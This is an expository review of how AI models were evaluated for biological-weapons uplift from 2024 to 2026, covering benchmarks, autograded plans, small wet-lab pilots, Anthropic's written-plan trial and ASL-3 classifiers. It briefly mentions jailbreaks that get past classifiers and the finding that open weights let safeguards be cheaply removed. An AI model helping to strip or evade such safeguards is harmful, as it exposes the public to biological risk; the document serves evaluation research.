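The public had to wait until 19 November for the results for Claude, four weeks after the model's release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. It also publishes only some of its findings, and it withheld those on biology for both models. This does not show that the findings were alarming, because an institute might equally withhold a reassuring result to protect its test questions.

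### What the biology tests found

The published biology results therefore come only from US AISI. They are benchmark scores, not measurements of uplift.

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. It chose this over a test of textbook facts because models already matched experts on many such tests, so it would have learned little from a slightly higher score. It used five of the eight categories and compared the models with PhD-level biologists who had answered the same kinds of question. In two categories, the biologists had used software tools, so US AISI also gave the models tools for analysing biological sequences.

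The experts had been allowed to skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer every one. To make the scores comparable, it credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each question they had skipped. For example, an expert who got 70 of 100 four-option questions right and skipped 20 would receive 20 × ¼ = 5 extra points and score 75%.

The table shows how each model performed compared with the experts.

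| Category | Questions | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (with tools) | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Multi-step cloning work (with tools) | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols and troubleshooting | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

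US AISI thought the first three categories were the most relevant to biological risk. It found that software tools substantially improved answers about sequences but had little or no effect on answers about cloning.

The cloning row is less certain than the others because it is based on only 33 questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33), or about nine percentage points, compared with about two points for 600 questions.

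When the evaluators gave o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, it performed about as well as the experts. They did not repeat this with the sequence questions because of the cost. The single-attempt score therefore understates how much o1 could help a user who can afford to ask a question 20 times.

Newer models have long since replaced both systems, so the scores in the table do not show what a model can do in 2026.

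US AISI's conclusions about the method have lasted better. It regarded a multiple-choice benchmark as a preliminary test, most useful when a model falls far short of experts. For a model that matches experts on the benchmark, US AISI suggested uplift studies in which people carry out practical work in a laboratory. Without such evidence, it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk.

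US AISI also pointed out that its questions covered ordinary research and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. Because LAB-Bench is public, its questions could have been in a model's training data. UK AISI reduced this risk in its cybersecurity tests by using some private tasks.

### Why evaluators wanted longer answers

A model can sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options. To see how much this mattered, US AISI removed the options from 200 of the sequence questions. In four of the five groups of questions, o1 and most of the other models did worse without them. Many of o1's wrong answers were near misses, such as 380 where the correct number was 379. A model that had worked out 380 could still have picked 379 from a list of options.

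UK AISI went further by asking models for whole plans. In *Long-Form Tasks*, which the institute published in December 2024, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short questions measure what a model knows, but a person who wants help with an experiment also needs the model to reason and plan. They add that specialists invent most benchmark questions, so it is unclear whether a real user would need the answers. A single average score for all of biology can also hide a narrow field in which a model is unusually capable.

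They considered human uplift studies the gold standard, and UK AISI had run several. But these studies were too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so the authors designed a substitute that a computer could run and mark. It works as follows:

1. The evaluators ask the model for detailed instructions to achieve a broad scientific goal. A good answer runs to more than 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 300 for an ordinary test question.
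2. In some runs they ask general follow-up questions, or have a second copy of the model criticise the plan, and let the model revise it. They also vary whether the model can search the web or read a set of papers that experts have selected.
3. A second AI system, the autograder, compares the plan with a marking guide written by specialists and gives it a score from 0 to 10. To earn each score, a plan must also meet every requirement for the lower ones. A plan below 5 lacks something essential and would fail, while the authors call a plan at 5 or above "feasible".
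4. The autograder marks each plan ten times, and the evaluators take the median score.
5. For each task, two human experts check five of the plans that the autograder considered feasible.

On the strict scale, as with OpenAI's accuracy measure, one early omission can give an otherwise excellent plan a low score. UK AISI therefore also awarded partial credit of one to four points for each requirement a plan met, wherever the requirement came in the guide.

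The published example is a harmless task, the genetic modification of a garden plant. The autograder judged 86% of the plans from o1-preview, an early version of o1, feasible, compared with 61% from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the LAB-Bench scores, these figures are dated.

The scores were also doubtful at the time. Human experts lowered the score of more than 70% of the plans they checked. Many of the disagreements concerned a requirement to name one component exactly, which the autograder tended to overlook. The paper did not settle whether the autograder was too lenient or the guide too strict. Because the experts saw only plans that had already passed, they could catch scores that were too high but not good plans that the autograder had wrongly failed. For example, the autograder would have marked down a sound method that was missing from the guide, a risk the paper acknowledged.

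They had no scores from human experts attempting the same tasks, and only a few specialists had set the standard for a feasible plan. As one remedy, they considered dividing each task into steps, estimating the chance that each step would work and multiplying the results. A plan with ten steps that each work 90% of the time would succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, but one misunderstanding could easily spoil several.

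The method's tasks also end with a written document. Pencharz and colleagues thought these tasks could substitute for uplift studies in which people write plans, but they were unsure whether the tasks could do the same for laboratory studies, where experiments fail and people have to work out why.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

LAB-Bench and the garden plant required none of the sensitive knowledge that DSIT had cited as a reason for governments to do this work, though UK AISI's unpublished biology tests may have used it. In the United States, defence, intelligence and energy agencies held much of that knowledge, while US AISI was part of a standards body.

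On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results appeared, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). They would coordinate research and testing on subjects that, according to MeriTalk, included chemical and biological security, nuclear security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. NIST (2024) linked the taskforce to a recent presidential memorandum on AI and national security and expected more agencies to join.

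The energy department's laboratories were an important addition for biology because they have scientists who can design experiments and the facilities to run them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that it was one of ten national laboratories to join (PNNL, 2024). Los Alamos, another department laboratory, had by then begun a separate partnership with OpenAI to study how people use a model while doing laboratory work.

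## 2024 to 2025: Los Alamos and OpenAI test novices in a laboratory

On 10 July 2024, just over five months after OpenAI released the results of its written trial with GPT-4, the company and Los Alamos announced that they would study how a model helps people with physical laboratory work. OpenAI (2024) gave mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, as an example of why written answers were not enough. Someone may know that an experiment requires mass spectrometry, and even write out the steps correctly, but be unable to perform it on a real sample.

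Los Alamos designed the experiment and provided the laboratory and staff, while OpenAI provided the models and advice on how they worked. Los Alamos paid for the project from its internal research fund, according to its short summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The researchers were therefore more independent than OpenAI's own staff had been in the GPT-4 trial. But the two organisations had other business together. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install o1 or a similar model on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three national laboratories. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), described the biology project as a "successful earlier collaboration" on the risk of bioweapons, although the partners had not yet published any results.

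### From the announcement to the experiment

The partners described the project differently from the start. OpenAI wrote mainly about helping scientists use AI safely, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) wrote mainly about biological threats and whether models that handle sound and images as well as text could make it easier for a non-expert to create one. OpenAI also called the Los Alamos group in charge of such work the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, but Los Alamos called it the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group.

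OpenAI's announcement said the study would test both experienced professionals and novices, while Los Alamos's mentioned only experts. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* reported that in the first experiment, someone without skill in molecular biology would use AI while modifying bacteria to produce insulin. The actual experiment was close to this, but the paper that appeared in December 2025 describes a smaller study than OpenAI had announced.

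| | OpenAI's plan, July 2024 | The study in the paper, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, with voice and vision | o1, with a tool for online research |
| Participants | Experts and novices | Ten novices |
| Laboratory work | Several standard tasks, possibly including genetic modification, cell culture and cell separation | One three-day task, the genetic modification of bacteria |

The absence of experts matters because OpenAI had given the experts in its written trial a less restricted model than the students, so the trial did not establish which group gains more. A laboratory study in which both groups used the same model could have helped to answer this.

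### The red button

OpenAI had expected voice and vision to suit beginners, who could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask about it instead of describing the problem in writing. But while preparing the study, the Los Alamos team tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT, which took in video and speech as well as text, and participants found it distracting. Some complained that it interrupted too often with questions or that its voice annoyed them, and they had trouble placing the camera to show the bench properly.

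The model also gave false instructions about equipment. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a scientist at the University of Virginia, recounts that the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on a device that had none. An experienced technician would ignore the instruction, but a beginner cannot easily tell whether the model is wrong or the button is out of sight.

The team switched to o1 and encouraged people to use Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web at length and writes a report. These changes reduced the confusion over equipment, but they also meant the study no longer tested the features OpenAI had thought most useful for teaching bench skills.

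The researchers still expect vision and speech to be essential in any AI laboratory assistant for people with little skill. They noted that the interface was less polished than those of public products and that they gave volunteers only general instructions for using it. The volunteers' trouble with it is therefore weak evidence about how well a later version would work.

### Ten participants, two attempts

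Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never done laboratory work of this kind. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Over three days, each participant had to insert ready-made DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to produce a precursor of insulin. Participants passed or failed each day, mainly according to whether their bacteria had grown overnight, and anyone who failed could try again once. Mass spectrometry then showed whether the finished samples contained the precursor.

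| Outcome | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Chance could easily have produced the large gap in the first row. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four people who succeeded would be in the model group about 26% of the time. Under the same assumption, each of the other two rows would show a gap in the model's favour at least as large as the one observed 50% of the time.

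The paper is inconsistent about the second row. Its results table lists three successful controls, but its text describes only one control succeeding on the second attempt, which would make two of five. The individual participant records support three, because two controls who failed the first time completed the remaining days on their second try. Mass spectrometry did not confirm the protein in one of those two samples, so the text may include only confirmed successes. By that stricter standard, the model group also loses one success, falling from four to three. The groups differ by one participant under either standard, but comparing the table's four with the text's two mixes the standards and doubles the gap.

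The participants failed nine times across both attempts, eight of them on the second day. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 passed the second day, compared with one of the four controls who reached it. If o1 helped at all, it probably helped on the second day, and a larger study could concentrate on that stage.

Besides the small numbers, the comparison is weakened by the help specialists gave to participants who got stuck. A beginner working alone would not have that help, and getting people past mistakes is part of what the model was supposed to do. The help could have hidden a benefit of the model by getting participants in the control group past points where they would otherwise have failed. It could also have made the model look useful when it wasn't, if the group using the model happened to get more help.

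The task was also too easy to separate the groups once people had a second attempt. Three of the five controls finished, so even a perfect result in the model group would not have been statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large 22% of the time.

### How Los Alamos reported the result

Los Alamos National Laboratory published its summary in July 2025, five months before the paper. It wrote that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments, for good or malicious purposes. The laboratory did not give the number of participants or mention the control group, in which most people also finished the task without the model. It also stated that participants had learned to make bacteria "produce and purify insulin", but the task in the paper involved no purification.

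The paper is more cautious, presenting the work as a pilot and acknowledging that two groups of five are too small for statistical conclusions. Most readers would take the summary's phrase "ways AI can uplift" to mean that the experiment had demonstrated uplift, which it had not. The phrase could also refer to how a model might help, which the researchers did observe. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes the safer claim that the company had worked with Los Alamos to study AI's role in laboratory settings.

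### Judging the task by the team's own criteria

The researchers drew their five properties of a good proxy task (safety, resolution, representativeness, segmentation and objectivity) partly from running the pilot, which helps explain why their own task falls short of some of them.

The task was safe because the bacteria only had to make a precursor of a common medicine. Scoring was also fairly objective, because evaluators could determine most results from bacterial growth and mass spectrometry rather than by judging a participant's technique.

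The test had poor resolution because three of the five controls finished. Only one control succeeded on the first attempt, which suggests that allowing a single attempt would have separated the groups better. But it would also have made the test less realistic, since a determined attacker would not stop after one failure.

The task was also not very representative. The participants had ready-made DNA, a working laboratory and people to help when things went wrong, and genetically modifying bacteria is among the more routine techniques in biology. Success at it is weak evidence that the same person could do harder work alone.

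The researchers divided the task into three days but did not fully separate them, because someone who failed on the second day had to try again before going on to the third. The results therefore don't show how the people who struggled most would have done on the third day. The team could have fixed this by giving those people someone else's successful culture and letting them continue.

### Description over statistical power

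Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to formal hypothesis testing, so they would not call a study like theirs a failure for lacking statistical significance. They want several observers to take independent notes on the participants, and they give these observations the same weight as the success rates.

The red button is their best example. They noticed it by watching a few people, and no score on a multiple-choice benchmark would have revealed it. It led them to a possible safeguard that they could not have drawn from a risk ratio, in which models would refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This may not be a good policy, because it would inconvenience many students and legitimate researchers.

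As a rule of thumb, the researchers also suggest that the number of people in the group with the model should be about one divided by the probability that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people.

There is some sense in this. An attacker who gives up only 1% of the time after a failure would make about 100 attempts, on average, if none of them worked. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The probability of succeeding before giving up is

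0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50.

A success rate that looks negligible in one session can give a persistent attacker about an even chance of succeeding over many attempts, so a study of such attackers needs to be able to detect that low rate. This estimate treats attempts as independent, but in practice people learn from their failures or keep repeating the same mistake.

A study with 100 participants is too small to reliably detect a 1% chance of success. If each participant has that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising this to 95% takes about 300 people. By the researchers' rule of thumb, the pilot's group of five would suit an attacker who is not very determined, with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure. The researchers say that their rule does not make small studies sufficient, and that a larger study is more likely to capture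 the important ways in which people use a model.

The main objection to their approach is that a small descriptive study cannot show how large an effect might be. For the first attempt at Los Alamos, the risk ratio is 3, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 20. The approximation is crude with so few people, but even a better method would give a wide range. A reassuring result would have been equally hard to interpret. If all five people with a model fail at a difficult task, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate all five would fail about 5% of the time.

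Larger trials have the same problem when few people succeed. Active Site warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its summary of a later trial with 153 novices, that one or two lucky participants can swing the result of such a trial.

Romero-Severson and colleagues anticipate the objection that an uplift study should give one unambiguous answer, and reply that regulators and designers do not currently need one. This is the weakest step in their argument, because when the paper appeared, some developers were already choosing safeguards based partly on whether they could rule out serious uplift.

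Small samples also limit what a study can describe. Observers will probably notice a mistake that a model makes with most users, as it did with the red button, but they could easily miss rare advice that determines whether one person in 50 succeeds. A large trial can record people's conversations and errors as well as count successes. The paper's approach makes most sense as preparation for such a trial, to find out where people fail and whether the task is hard enough.

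### Other small pilots

Anthropic ran a similar pilot in 2024. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of its model Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without the model, so the task had the same weakness as the one at Los Alamos.

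Anthropic drew a different lesson from this. If beginners with only the internet can manage basic bench work, tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had thought. This lesson depends on how well the controls did and does not require a difference between the groups. The Los Alamos results are consistent with it. Three of the five controls there finished a three-day task that was new to them, although they had specialists to help. These results count against the view that a lack of hands-on skill stops beginners at the first step. They are much weaker evidence about advanced work, where there are more skills to learn and more chances to fail. Anthropic also stressed that its experiment was very small and its protocols fairly basic.

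UK AISI was also studying novices in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* refers to research on how using models affects people's success at laboratory tasks, and the institute hoped to release more of the results later. Transformer's article about the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, quotes the report's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. This claim is stronger than either American pilot could support because it concerns hard tasks, but it does not compare these novices with others who had no model, so it does not establish uplift.

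Hong and colleagues, who later ran the Active Site trial, say that earlier hands-on studies were rare and were short, limited to ten or fewer people, or both. They cite the work at Los Alamos, Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own pilot and helped pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

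## 2025: high test scores lead developers to add safeguards

The pilots at Los Alamos and Anthropic were too small to show whether a new model was dangerous. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more capable models and had to decide how much protection each one needed. They relied mainly on tests that end in an answer or a written plan. Scores on these tests were rising fast, even on questions about practical troubleshooting, which earlier benchmarks had mostly left out.

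### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. They designed it to measure how well a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment, as an experienced colleague would. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

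SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built the test. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. People without the relevant expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and the team removed any that they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image. The test excludes general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that the team considered too hazardous.

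The researchers gave each virologist questions from the areas of expertise that person had named. The virologists could use the internet, and they scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because those scores come from different sets of questions, the researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own set, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at the 81st percentile of the experts, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test appeared.

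In the version of the test that virologists took, a person had to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. If a virologist judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time, and the judgements were independent, they would get the whole question right only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the time. An average of 22% therefore doesn't mean that virologists misjudge four out of five problems in their own laboratories.

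The answer key is also a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the results to mean that models are surprisingly good at identifying this consensus, while individual experts are worse at it than the team expected. In a few cases, several models consistently disagreed with the key, and the researchers began to wonder how to measure progress once experts were no longer a reliable standard.

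The test's implications for novices are less clear. To ask its questions, a person must already be able to describe a failed experiment in detail, which is the objection Hong and colleagues raise against benchmarks in general. SecureBio accepts this to some degree, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems most likely to stop someone there. This is plausible, but a benchmark without human users cannot test it. The virologists could not settle it from experience either, because none of those the researchers asked used language models at work, although almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that matched their own performance.

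Later models have scored slightly higher than o3. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. This score is comparable to o3's only if both come from the same version of the test, because the format greatly affects scores.

According to the Center for AI Safety, xAI added safeguards to its systems because of the results. The researchers behind the test had recommended that developers leave the most hazardous virology skills out of public models and give access to those skills to scientists whose identity and institution they have checked.

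### Ruling a threshold in or out

Developers had written capability thresholds into their policies before the VCT existed. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training", a phrase BGR quotes from the company's footnotes. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes Google DeepMind's first threshold as similar.

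No benchmark measures any of these abilities directly. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report published with the models in May 2025, Anthropic divides its tests by what they can establish. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard and realistic enough that passing it would be good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that rule-in tests usually require human uplift trials, which are much harder to run, and that most of its own tests are rule-out tests.

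In sample text for an imaginary developer, McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with a real experiment. If a model scores higher, it might have that ability or might only be good at multiple-choice questions, so the developer needs further tests.

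A developer's policy then has to specify what happens when a model passes the easy tests and nobody has run the hard ones. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. As models improve and pass more rule-out tests, the company must add safeguards unless it can find a harder test that the model fails.

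### Anthropic's written-task trial

In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It hired the outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with extended reasoning and web research features but no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

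| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

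This caution makes sense because the trial was small. If each group had nine people and the ± figures describe the spread of individual scores, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If the ± figures are instead margins of error for the averages, the interval is wider. Either way, the data are compatible with a true ratio above 2.8.

Ho and Berg point out that the upper limit, five times the control group's score, would be 125%, and that Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, the highest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The trial could only have shown that a model was below the threshold or been inconclusive. Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggest that this means the gain as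 a share of the assisted group's score, which would be (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8 for a ratio of 5 and about 0.6 for Opus 4.

These ratios compare average marks, so they are not risk ratios. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, whether or not the person had used Claude. The result is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write much more complete plans than they could have written with basic internet resources, but not that anyone could have carried one out. Anthropic called written trials substantially weaker stand-ins for real situations and said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative.

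Anthropic's other tests were no more conclusive.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Four categories of LAB-Bench | Human level in all four | Reached in three |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
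| Expert red-teaming by Deloitte | Overall judgement | More risk in some areas, but critical errors remained |

On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold in, but the company did not treat a single automated test as decisive. The VCT result can't have been decisive either, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it with its ordinary safeguards. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the 33 questions about weapons, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The company was more confident about its next threshold, which concerns help to moderately resourced state programmes. It ruled that threshold out because Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on most of the relevant tests.

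### The precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. It kept the less capable Sonnet 4 at Level 2. Test scores were only part of the reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to apply ASL-3 to its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted to prepare before they were required and to start finding faults in its safeguards. It then saw no reason in the test results to change the plan. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

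At Level 2, Anthropic mainly relied on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. At Level 3, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of harmful information. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly benefit from repeated help over a long period, so the company did not try to block every isolated fact. It also offered a reward to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions so that legitimate research could continue.

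The other half of the standard covers theft, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any classifier. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so these limits give staff more time to notice a theft.

Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It announced that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections and might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. Press coverage described the same uncertainty in more alarming terms. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported the view of Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic.

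OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In June it had still considered o3 below its High threshold. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run software and do multi-step research. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the product as High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. In August, OpenAI classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in almost identical wording.

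The agent's web access also made it harder to test. OpenAI warned that the model might look up answers it was meant to work out, which would inflate its score as a measure of reasoning. A user may not care how the model found an answer, but someone might also have found it with only a search engine.

In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI wanted strong evidence before it would say that the model helped people, but in 2025 both companies added safeguards because they lacked strong evidence that their models did not help. The 2025 approach is easier to defend for decisions about safeguards, because an unnecessary filter does much less harm than a missed danger. However, the safeguards are not evidence of real-world uplift, since the companies added them when the available tests could no longer rule it out.

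### What the developers disclosed

Outsiders could check this reasoning only if developers explained how they had tested their models. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, lists what a model report should contain. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- Relevance to the threat: which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would rule the ability in or out, and an example question.
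- Construction and scoring: how many questions there are, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well the graders agree.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the best performance.
- Performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty in them, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison was not suitable.
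- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long it had to consider the results before release.

McCaslin and colleagues give full, half or no credit for each criterion. Developers may withhold dangerous details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the report. The standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well with a badly designed test if the report gave readers enough information to see its flaws.

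In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped to write, to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The developers had published them before STREAM existed.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single test came close to meeting that many. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The developers did not give example questions, fully describe their elicitation or specify what evidence would have changed their conclusions. The last omission is a particular problem for precautionary decisions. If a company says it cannot rule out a danger but does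 not say what result would have allowed it to, readers cannot tell how much the tests influenced the decision.

Other omissions changed what the scores seemed to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT. OpenAI used an easier version of the VCT with a single correct choice per question, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were already near the highest score it allowed.

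Several other developers disclosed much less. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for chemical and biological risks, including through red-teaming, but according to Ho and Berg it gave no details. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg had found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Meta had run one for the earlier Llama 3, and OpenAI had run one for GPT-4.

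The gap in Meta's reporting matters more than a similar gap from Anthropic would, because Meta published the weights of Llama 4. Gopal and colleagues had shown with Llama 2 that someone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Meta therefore could not have added a classifier as a precaution while it continued testing, as Anthropic did.

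### Epoch AI's review

Most of these tests measure written knowledge, a problem that better reporting would not have solved. Ho and Berg examined eight developers' evaluations and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most public benchmarks, models had gone from scoring below human experts in early 2023 to near-perfect scores. A benchmark can no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities once every new model gets almost everything right.

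Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the alternatives. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory methods, but an attacker could simply read the correct version. They also disputed Anthropic's description of the VCT as saturated. Anthropic had used the word because its models had passed the expert average, but the best score was 43.8%, which left a lot of room for improvement. The test could therefore still be used to compare models, though no longer to show that a model was worse than experts.

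They identified two objections from sceptics that the tests did not address: the need for physical skill, and the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They thought both objections had some merit but might be overstated. Virologists did not seem to consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

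Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards, because the tests covered a good part of the development process and left the danger plausible. Both conclusions can hold because justifying a reversible precaution takes less evidence than establishing that a model gives people a new ability.

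To reduce the uncertainty, they suggested that developers run laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months, instead of for every new model. They warned that even these trials could overstate the benefit to an attacker if the task was too simple, or understate it if the trial was too short.

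## 2025 to 2026: a laboratory trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial of the kind Ho and Berg wanted was starting at about the time they wrote. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the research non-profit Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, had 153 novices do bench work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them could use the leading language models of the day, and the rest had only the internet. The Los Alamos pilot, by comparison, had ten participants and a three-day task.

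Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without. But only nine of the 153 participants completed it, so the result is compatible with anything from models lowering the success rate to models more than doubling it.

### The participants and their tasks

The researchers recruited adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study.

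The participants were new to laboratory work but were not typical members of the public. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115, one standard deviation above the population average of 100. A random sample of adults would probably have done worse on the laboratory tasks.

They attempted five tasks:

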